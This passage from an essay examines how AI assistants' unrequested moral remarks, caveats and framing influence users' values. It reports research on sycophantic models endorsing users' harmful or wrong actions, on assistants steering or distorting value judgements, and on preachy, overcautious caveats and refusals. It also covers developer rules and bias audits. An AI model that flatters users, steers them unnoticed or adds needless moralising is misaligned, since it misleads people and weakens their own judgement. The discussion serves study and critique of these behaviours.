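2. She doesn't notice it.
3. She can't easily compare it with other sources.
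4. Millions of other people receive the same lean.

Unrequested influence on values can't be wrong in itself, or most child-rearing would be wrong. Teachers and laws also shape people's values without their asking. A friend who tells you, unasked, that you were unfair to your sister may be doing you a favour. Baron treats manipulativeness as one extreme and says that the opposite extreme, such as keeping useful advice to yourself or letting a drunk guest drive home, is also a vice. An unrequested remark can also contain a fact that the user would want, such as that her cooking method may be illegal.

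Still, friends and laws are subject to checks that assistants mostly lack. Your friend knows you and your sister, and if you tell your friend to mind her own business, she'll probably remember. Voters can get a law repealed. I think an assistant may offer an opinion when the user asks for one, but otherwise it needs some other justification. A serious danger or a useful fact is often enough, though a general wish to improve the user probably isn't.

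The complaint that users don't notice the influence applies more to framing than to the moral caveats that annoy people, because caveats are among the most visible parts of an answer. The cook can see the word "cruel" and decide that it's nonsense, but she may follow a ranking based on humaneness without questioning it.

People can read a sentence without noticing its effect on them, and most people who wrote with biased assistants denied that the assistants had influenced them. But we seldom notice how our friends change us either. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, offer a more useful standard. They define hidden influence as influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. A single remark doesn't meet that definition, but a slant spread over a thousand answers may, because people can detect it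 only by comparing many of them.

Comparing sources is in some ways easier than ever. The cook can put her question to three assistants in a minute, or ask one of them to defend the traditional lobster boil, which someone with a single local newspaper could not do. I find this a strong objection to the third complaint for political questions that users already know are controversial. It is weaker for everyday requests, because hardly anyone seeks a second opinion on the moral assumptions in a recipe. Comparison also fails when the sources agree. Chatbots mostly agree in preferring existing policies, so a user who checked one against another might mistake the agreement for confirmation.

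The remaining objection is scale. On contested questions, nobody can be sure that an assistant's lean is a good one, and a mistake that reaches everyone has no opposite mistakes to cancel it out. Influencing so many people also gives the company a lot of power. When the influence is good, scale arguably makes it better, and few people would complain if an assistant made a hundred million users slightly more honest.

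In *Power to Nudge*, Schmidt examines a similar worry about governments. Critics argue that nudges are less conspicuous than taxes or bans and therefore harder for citizens to control, so a government with broad power to nudge has uncontrolled power over people. Schmidt answers that governments can nudge openly and under democratic control. This answer is harder to apply to a company, which has customers instead of voters. Customers can leave because of an assistant's lean only if they know about it. Publishing the rules an assistant is supposed to follow would help, but those rules won't include a lean that nobody intended.

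None of the four complaints is enough alone to make unintended influence objectionable. Together they make a decent case against a consistent slant on contested questions that is built into framing and shared by several popular assistants. The case against warning a cook that the pot will spit is very weak, because the cook can see the warning and easily check it. An explicit moral remark falls in between, since it is open but unrequested, and millions of people may get the same one.

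### Silence also teaches

A critic of premise 4 could say that the discussion wrongly assumes an assistant can be neutral. If someone describes treating his brother badly and the assistant just helps him word an unfriendly email, he may conclude that he did nothing wrong. So an assistant that stops making moral remarks would still influence users, perhaps for the worse.

The best evidence for this comes from research on sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on requests for advice, descriptions of harmful acts and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The models' responses endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people's responses did. On 2,000 posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models' responses supported the poster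 51 percent of the time. They also endorsed 47 percent of the harmful acts, which included deception and forgery.

In one case from the study, reported by the technology news site The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was all right. The top human answer explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

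The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns.

| Effect of approval, compared with disapproval | Imagined conflicts | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
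| Belief that one was in the right | 43–62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 21–28% lower | 10% lower |

For real conflicts, the second difference was about half a point on a 7-point scale. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict, and 75 percent of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received approving ones. Whether the reply was warm or machine-like, and whether participants thought a human had written it, made no significant difference to these judgements. People preferred the approving versions and trusted them more, so a company that trains its assistant on users' ratings has a reason to keep the flattery.

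The experiments compared approval with disapproval, so they can't show how much of the gap came from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them sorry. They are still evidence that an assistant's moral verdict affects people who are discussing their own conduct with it. The researchers explain that they had no neutral version because people often took "neutral" replies as implied approval, which supports the claim that users also learn from what an assistant leaves unsaid.

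There is a serious case for assistants that voice moral concerns. Someone who asks for help in a quarrel with his brother often knows only one side of it, and an adviser who never questions that side gives little useful advice. The brother will have to live with the result but can't speak up in the conversation. A person who values honesty in friends might reasonably want it from an assistant too. Holding back can also be a moral failure when the stakes are high. If a user mentions that he is about to drive home drunk, hardly anyone would want the assistant to answer only his question about the quickest route.

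Influence can be reduced even if, as the neutrality objection shows, it can't be eliminated. Hausman and Welch find it more threatening when someone adds an influence on people's choices than when something would have shaped those choices anyway. A lobster recipe has to give some method, but it doesn't have to add that the other method is cruel. In the quarrel, an assistant could ask how the brother might see things without ruling on who was right. This could make a real difference, since Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were significantly less likely to mention the other person's perspective, but they didn't separately test a reply that asks about it.

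We can also learn little from the evidence on sycophancy about remarks in answers to practical questions, because the participants were thinking about their own behaviour. Whether users take an assistant's silence as approval also depends on the request. A man might take help with a cold email as approval, but nobody takes a cooking time that way.

### How to tell learning from distortion

If some moral influence is welcome, we need a way to tell it from the kind that isn't. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) offers the most detailed criteria so far. The study, whose lead author is from Anthropic, examines about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 to find those that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The Decoder illustrates the difference with a user in a troubled relationship who asks whether her partner is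 manipulative. If the assistant simply agrees, it could distort her view of the facts. If it tells her to put self-protection before communication, it may displace values she really holds. If it drafts an angry message and she sends it, she has done something she might not have done herself.

The researchers distinguish the potential for distortion from distortion that has already happened. The potential for distorted value judgements is severe when a user systematically hands over moral judgement to the assistant, for example by saying that she trusts only its ethical guidance. It is mild when she occasionally asks for an opinion but still makes her own judgements.

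The test for actual distortion is stricter. The user must have adopted a value or moral stance from the conversation and later express regret or discomfort about it, or disown it, because of the assistant's influence. "You made me think X was okay, but it's not who I am" would count. Genuine moral learning doesn't count, even when someone changes her position. Arguing back, feeling that the new view fits her deeper commitments, and describing it as her own decision all suggest that she has learned in this way.

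Severe potential for distorted value judgements appeared in about 1 in 2,100 conversations. At the researchers' illustrative volume of a hundred million conversations a day, that would be nearly 50,000 daily. The risk was concentrated in personal matters. Moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of distortion appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1 percent of those about software. When value judgements were at risk, users had nearly always asked for a verdict and rarely objected to it.

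These rates are approximate because a Claude model did the rating. In a check, its ratings on a four-level scale matched those of human raters exactly 74 percent of the time and came within one level 96 percent of the time.

The study found no case of actual value distortion in that week's conversations. The researchers warn against taking comfort from this, because their method could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation. They also found no clear example to check their test against. The test seems to have flagged some cases in a separate set of user-rated conversations, since the paper reports that users rated those cases well below average.

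We can conclude even less from the study's lack of findings on routine caveats. It mainly measured how far users handed over their judgement, whereas premise 4 concerns influence they didn't ask for. Its first filter was also designed to remove ordinary how-to questions, so a recipe with a mild remark about lobsters would probably never have been rated.

The study also treats approval differently from Cheng, Lee and colleagues. Its researchers don't count agreeing with a user's own value judgements as distorting them, and they mainly treat sycophancy as a risk to people's understanding of the facts. But in the experiments on quarrels, approval left people surer that they had behaved well and less willing to apologise, so an assistant's agreement can move people further from their own values.

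### Three cases

Suppose the cook asks whether lobsters feel pain. She reads the evidence, objects that a lobster's nervous system is nothing like hers, considers the reply and decides to stop boiling them alive. By the criteria in *Who's in Charge?*, this is genuine learning, and it's hard to disagree. But the criteria mostly concern how she reached her view, and much less what the assistant told her. If the assistant had left out every good argument on the other side, she could still have argued back and made the conclusion her own. A fair test would also have to examine the assistant's answers.

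Suppose another cook gets a remark about animal suffering with every meat recipe. She finds the remarks tiresome and never thinks them through. After a year, she writes "I guess you're right" and stops cooking meat, mostly to get some peace. Under the criteria, such grudging agreement is a sign of distortion only if she later says that the new value wasn't really hers. Until then, the verdict is "unknown". The pressure account of manipulation doesn't require her to disown the value, because it counts nagging as manipulation even when it is done openly. I think the pressure account is right here. The influence was wrong because it worked through repetition when it should have worked through reasons, and this was true before she regretted anything. The study would have missed her case anyway, because it examined each conversation separately.

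The third cook never noticed any remarks. Her assistant always ranked methods by how much the animal suffers, and over two years she came to care about animals generally, which she is glad about. The change can't count as distortion because she doesn't regret it, but it isn't a clear case of moral learning either, because she didn't reflect on the assistant's view. Her gladness is weak evidence that the change was good, because the change may have produced it. She might also be glad if an assistant had slowly made her indifferent to animals.

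But dismissing every value that someone acquired without noticing would be too strict. Most people got their concern for fairness that way, from parents who never argued for it, and they don't consider it any less their own.

One test is whether the influence depended on her ignorance. The philosopher Alan Strudler, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that a chain of events counts as manipulation if it changes someone's behaviour "only because the person is unaware" of it. Suppose the assistant had told the cook at the start that it ranks methods by suffering. If she would have ended up with the same values, the lack of disclosure made no difference and she has little to complain about. If she would have discounted the ranking, as people warned about a persuasive chatbot partly did in Orchinik and Rand's experiment, then she has a complaint even though she likes the result.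 Nobody can run this test on one cook, but researchers could disclose the ranking to half of a large group and see whether the other half's values change more.

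## How an assistant can limit influence it does not intend

A company can reduce an assistant's influence on users' values but can't eliminate it. OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed rules on moralising, caveats and steering. There is much less evidence on whether their models follow these rules, and nobody seems to have tested whether following them affects users' values.

### The developers' rules

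In 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* listed "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among its models' default behaviours. Taken literally, that would stop an assistant from arguing a case even when a user asked it to. By February 2025, OpenAI's aim had changed to avoiding "steering users with an agenda" while still giving critical feedback (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*).

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says steering can include manipulation, hiding relevant facts, emphasising some viewpoints and omitting others, and refusing to discuss controversial topics. If a user writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind", the assistant should now make the case for taxes. If someone asks whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe laws, norms and cultural views without taking a side. But it should say plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong. OpenAI's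 summaries of two later revisions, in its *Model Release Notes*, mention no change to these rules.

The ban on steering covers an assistant that pursues "an agenda of its own", but an assistant can lean consistently to one side without having an agenda. A separate rule on objectivity covers more of these cases. Under it, the assistant should present the strongest arguments on each side and give them attention in proportion to their acceptance and evidence. OpenAI illustrates this rule with a user who asks whether to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder. The unacceptable answer, which the company calls "overly moralistic", favours adoption for ethical, environmental and social reasons. The acceptable answer gives the advantages of both, but it begins by saying that adoption can save a life, which a dog breeder might also consider a lean.

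Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lists needless caveats and moralising when nobody asked for ethical guidance among the faults of an overcautious assistant. Anthropic also asks Claude to encourage independent thinking and be wary of promoting its own views, because Claude talks with so many people that nudging them towards those views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. The constitution includes a test much like Strudler's: if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. This test is better at catching deliberate manipulation than unintended bias, because an assistant can't disclose a bias it doesn't know about.

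In 2025, guidance for contractors working on Google's and Meta's models also described "preachy" replies as something to avoid. But contractors may not notice preaching they agree with, just as participants in Jakesch and colleagues' writing experiment seldom noticed a bias they shared.

### Whether the models have changed

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (March 2026) announced an update to ChatGPT's most-used model that would reduce unnecessary caveats and dead ends. 9to5Mac quotes the company as saying it is also "toning down overly defensive or moralizing preambles before answering the question". Both descriptions come from OpenAI, and neither includes a count of moralising replies before and after the update.

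The closest thing to a measurement is a test of how well models follow the rules as a whole. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) used AI models to help write 596 short prompts covering 225 specific requirements. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply five times from 1 to 7, and a reply passed if its median grade was 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72 percent of the time, GPT-5 Instant 82 percent and GPT-5.3 Instant 84 percent.

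The improvement since GPT-4o is large, though some of it may be because the rules changed after OpenAI trained that model. The difference between GPT-5 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant is about 12 replies, which could easily be due to chance. The overall score also covers everything from factual accuracy to following an instruction to answer in haiku, so a model could stop moralising altogether and barely improve its score. Because the graders judged one reply at a time, they would have passed a slight slant that appeared in every answer.

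OpenAI also says that refusals should never be preachy, but Li and colleagues found that its models' refusals were becoming more judgemental. They tested only harmful prompts, so the finding doesn't show whether ordinary answers now moralise less.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons why models don't always behave as intended. Training can lag behind the rules or accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and it can't cover every situation. A model can also learn to give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave differently elsewhere. For instance, an assistant might learn to stop using the word "cruel" but still rank every recipe by how the animal dies.

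### Which caveats to keep

OpenAI's rule of thumb is that an assistant should express uncertainty when doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. The reason to hedge is stronger when the uncertainty is greater and the possible mistake is worse. Similar logic applies to safety warnings. In one example, a user who is streaming video to the assistant walks away from a lit stove. The assistant should say nothing at first, but speak up when black smoke rises from the pan.

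By this standard, "I can't be sure without knowing its weight" is a poor hedge in the lobster reply. The cook learns from it that the cooking time might be wrong, but not what to do about it. "Add a few minutes if it's over 600 grams" addresses the same uncertainty in a way she can act on.

Referrals to professionals can improve in the same way. OpenAI still asks for a short disclaimer or referral on medical, legal and financial questions, but its example answer to someone who gets dizzy on standing up recommends a doctor only if the dizziness is sudden, frequent or severe, or the person has other relevant conditions.

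A referral can be much more informative if it says when it applies. In the earlier example, one in five people needed a professional but nearly everyone got a referral, so a user learned almost nothing from getting one. Suppose the answer instead names warning signs that appear in 80 percent of people who need a professional and 10 percent of those who don't. A user with those signs should raise her estimated chance of needing one from 20 percent to 67 percent, and a user without them should lower hers to 5 percent. These invented numbers show how a condition can make a caveat more useful and less like a general lesson in deferring to experts.

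The main problem with cutting caveats is that some people need them. Most people who ask how to clean a bathroom may know that mixing bleach with vinegar releases a toxic gas, but the assistant can't tell who doesn't. When it asks whether a caveat could change the user's decision, it therefore has to consider anyone who might plausibly have sent that message, and give more weight to severe harms. By that test, it would clearly keep the warning about the gas but could drop a reminder that cleaning products vary.

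User feedback is a bad guide to which warnings to cut. If a warning prevents one injury for every 10,000 people who read it, all 10,000 spend time reading it, and even the person who avoided the injury may never know that the warning helped. A company that relies on ratings will learn that the warning annoys people but not that it prevents injuries. OpenAI says that its March update directly reflects user feedback, which is a good reason to remove tedious phrases but a weak one to remove safety information. Before dropping a class of warnings, a company could test whether people who don't see them make more mistakes, using questions where mistakes are harmless.

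OpenAI ranks a confident answer above a hedged one when the answer is right, but below it when the answer is wrong, so a company should cut hedges only where its model is usually right.

### Facts, reasons and partial help

An assistant can also state facts instead of giving a verdict. In one OpenAI example, a user asks whether it is bad that they take fentanyl twice a week. The unacceptable reply opens with the assistant saying it can't "in good conscience" endorse this. The acceptable one describes the drug's strength, the risk of overdose and where to find help. Both replies convey the danger, but the first also expresses the assistant's moral disapproval.

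Giving facts instead of verdicts should provoke less resistance, since people in the experiment by Cox and colleagues reacted worst to messages that told them what to do. Users can also check facts. However, the unacceptable answer about dogs consists largely of checkable reasons, and it still pushes towards adoption. Replacing verdicts with facts can leave an assistant's influence in place and make it harder to notice.

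An assistant can explain a refusal by citing a rule instead of a moral objection. OpenAI gives the example of a user who enjoys erotica with his wife and asks why the assistant won't write any. The assistant may reply that company policy currently prohibits it, but defending the restriction as wise counts as a violation. Citing the policy makes clear that the restriction is the company's decision, without implying anything about the couple.

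It is unclear whether an assistant has less influence when it refuses by citing a policy instead of making a moral argument. If Landes and colleagues are right about deference, a bare refusal may be as persuasive as one with a moral argument. A policy reason also gives the user less to argue with. If the company made the rule because it thinks the act is wrong, citing only the rule hides the real reason, and the assistant should give that reason to a user who asks for it.

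Partial help avoids some of these problems because the assistant has less to explain. OpenAI's version is called "safe completion", a training approach it introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025. Older models learned mainly to decide whether a request was acceptable and then to comply or refuse. Safe-completion training instead rewards replies that are as helpful as possible without containing anything unsafe. If a user asks how to build a remotely detonated bomb, the model should decline to give instructions for weapons but can explain how engineers approach remote activation in safe fields. When a user states an illegal aim, OpenAI often prefers a plain refusal.

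OpenAI's researchers reported that safe completion made models both safer and more helpful on requests that could serve good or bad ends. That result doesn't concern values, and partial help can leave users unaware that something is missing. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, the refusal that users liked best did this, so training on such ratings would teach a model to hide omissions. OpenAI guards against this by asking the assistant to explain briefly why it can't answer in full.

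### Viewpoints, settings and questions

Offering several viewpoints should reduce an assistant's pull toward one side, since Chong and Druckman found that opposing frames of similar strength tend to offset each other. But it also makes answers longer. Few people who ask for a recipe want three ethical traditions' views on animal welfare, and including them would make the issue seem more important to the cook even if the assistant treated every side fairly.

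Someone also has to decide which viewpoints to include and how much space to give each. If space depends on current acceptance, as the objectivity rule partly requires, a minority view will get less because few people hold it. In 1800, an assistant following that rule might have given little space to the case against slavery. The exception for fundamental rights now covers slavery, but it can't cover practices accepted today that people will later see as equivalent.

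Alternatively, users could choose how much commentary they get. OpenAI distinguishes hard rules, which nobody can override, from defaults, which users and developers can override. The assistant can adapt its tone to the context, but it should depart from objectivity only when explicitly instructed to. A user who is tired of hearing both sides can say so, and the assistant should then argue from her perspective for the rest of the conversation.

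A setting for moral remarks respects users who know what they want, but most people probably won't change it, so most users would still get the company's default. The setting also doesn't address framing that users haven't noticed. And people may switch off the criticism they most need. Someone who has treated his brother badly, for example, has a reason to choose the version that never mentions it.

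An assistant could instead ask before commenting: "Would you like to know how the methods compare for the lobster?" The cook can say no, and if she says yes, she has requested the comment. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) suggest, but did not test, a similar approach to personal conflicts, in which a model could ask questions that help users reason before it validates their side.

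Asking isn't neutral, because the cook learns from the question that some people consider the lobster's welfare. Asking can also become a habit, and an offer to discuss ethics after every recipe would soon be as tiresome as the remarks it replaced. Two weeks after releasing GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI updated it to cut down on endings such as "If you want…", which it called teaser-style phrasing.

An assistant that has a concern can base it on the user's own goals and values rather than the assistant's. In another case from OpenAI, a user who is furious at work asks for a resignation letter. The assistant recalls that she is saving for a home and wants a stable income, and points out that quitting tomorrow could delay those goals. But the reply that OpenAI labels acceptable also withholds the letter while suggesting alternatives, which seems too much for an adult who has said what she wants.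 The assistant could have written the letter and added one sentence about the savings. Her priorities may also have changed since she mentioned the house.

### Why a notice is a weak remedy

Warning people about an assistant's answers, though simpler than changing them, did not reduce a biased assistant's influence in the writing experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues. Ibrahim and colleagues found much the same for a flattering assistant in their study of warning labels.

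The researchers had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as justified. One group saw no banner, and the others saw one above the chat throughout. The mildest banner said only that the chatbot was AI, and it had no detectable effect. A second added that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and a third also said that this had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

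| Effect compared with no label (Cohen's d) | Warning about agreement | Warning about agreement and harm |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

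People who saw the stronger warnings trusted the chatbot a little less, but they were not reliably less sure of themselves or more willing to apologise, and they felt just as understood and cared for. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work through those feelings, which a warning doesn't change, and that people may accept that a bias affects others while doubting that it affects them.

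The contrast between perception and influence is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The estimated effects on people's belief that they were right are only slightly smaller than those on perceived objectivity. The margins of error also allow a reduction in that belief of up to about 0.2, more than the 0.15 the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. The evidence of little effect is firmer for willingness to repair the relationship, at least with the strongest banner, where any improvement was probably below 0.09. The labels may have helped slightly, but they clearly didn't solve the problem.

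A notice about routine moral remarks would probably do even less. The warning that worked in Orchinik and Rand's experiment prepared people for an open debate. A cook who reads "This assistant may reflect particular values" doesn't know which values, or which line of the recipe to discount. The company can't tell her unless it has measured the assistant's bias, and then it might as well reduce that bias. She would also probably come to ignore a permanent notice, as she would other caveats.

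### Auditing the answers

To measure an assistant's lean, a company can write pairs of prompts that differ mainly in their political or moral direction. For example, one user might ask for a toast for a brother who has just shot his first deer, and another for a brother who has just finished his first year as a vegan. Neither user asks what the assistant thinks of hunting or veganism.

Raters would then score whether each reply contains an unrequested judgement and whether any caveat could change what a sensible user does next. The symmetry score comes from comparing the two sides. In an invented example, 30 percent of 200 hunting toasts include a moral reservation, but only 5 percent of 200 vegan toasts do. The lean is 25 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7. If both figures were 30 percent, the lean would be zero even though the assistant was still adding moral reservations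 to many toasts. The audit should therefore report the total amount of judgement as well as the difference.

Smaller leans take more prompts to detect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 4 and 6 percent, an auditor would need about 1,900 replies for each side of the comparison. Collecting that many is practical because the replies come from models, which is the main advantage of auditing outputs over running trials on people.

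Raters should record which considerations come first and which are missing, as well as count moral remarks, because a recipe can rank methods by humaneness without comment. Some pairs of prompts should vary whether a policy is already in force instead of varying its politics, since an assistant that discourages left-wing and right-wing reforms equally may still favor the status quo. The raters should include people from both sides of each issue because they, like contractors, may miss preaching they agree with.

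Symmetric treatment isn't always right. An assistant shouldn't treat the claim that the Earth is flat like the claim that it is round, and it may be fair to warn users that one of two acts is illegal. The score helps locate differences in treatment, but someone still has to decide whether each one is justified.

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political even-handedness in autumn 2025. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, OpenAI used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. It scored replies for faults such as volunteering political opinions, covering one side more fully and dismissing the user's viewpoint. It reported about 30 percent less bias in GPT-5 than in earlier models, and signs of bias in fewer than 0.01 percent of real ChatGPT replies. The last figure is so low partly because most replies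 have nothing to do with politics.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* used 1,350 pairs of prompts with opposing political slants to check whether both sides got equally good help. The scores were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 95 percent for Claude Opus 4.1, 89 percent for GPT-5 and 66 percent for Meta's Llama 4. It separately scored refusals and whether replies acknowledged opposing arguments.

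These tests are useful, but they cover only part of the problem. Both used a language model as the grader, which may share the leanings of the model it grades. Anthropic's test concentrated on American politics and single replies. A high average score can hide a slight preference for the same side across thousands of answers that each pass. Prompts about taxes or abortion also can't show how an assistant responds to questions about dinner, a marriage or a job, where users are less likely to be on their guard. No audit of outputs can show how they affect the people who read them. That would take a long trial, which nobody has run.

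### Two ways to answer the cook

One defensible rewrite of the lobster reply answers only what the cook asked:

It needs to boil in salted water for about ten minutes if it weighs around 600 grams, and a few minutes longer if it's bigger. It's safer to use long tongs and stand back, because the pot will spit.

This version keeps the warning she can use and turns the hedge into an instruction, but drops any mention of the animal. It presents boiling a live lobster as normal, and a cook who would have wanted to know about a quicker way to kill it won't find out. If she is in England, it also leaves out that she may be breaking the law.

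The other version adds two sentences:

> A lobster boiled alive can take several minutes to die, while a competent cook can kill it within ten seconds by splitting it with a heavy knife. In England, the government says live boiling isn't an acceptable method.

The reply no longer uses the word "cruel", and the cook can check every claim in it. But it now raises a subject she didn't bring up, and the comparison makes sense only if the lobster's last minutes matter. It also points a beginner towards using a heavy knife on a struggling animal, which may be more dangerous than using the pot. Either version would be consistent with Anthropic's constitution, under which Claude should avoid moralising but also volunteer information that a user would probably want.

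For a cook in England, the longer reply is better because the legal point could easily change what she does. Elsewhere the choice is closer and depends on how many cooks would be glad to have the comparison. An assistant that remembers past conversations could give her the longer reply once and the shorter one from then on. She would have the facts without the repetition that could turn a single remark into a lasting influence.
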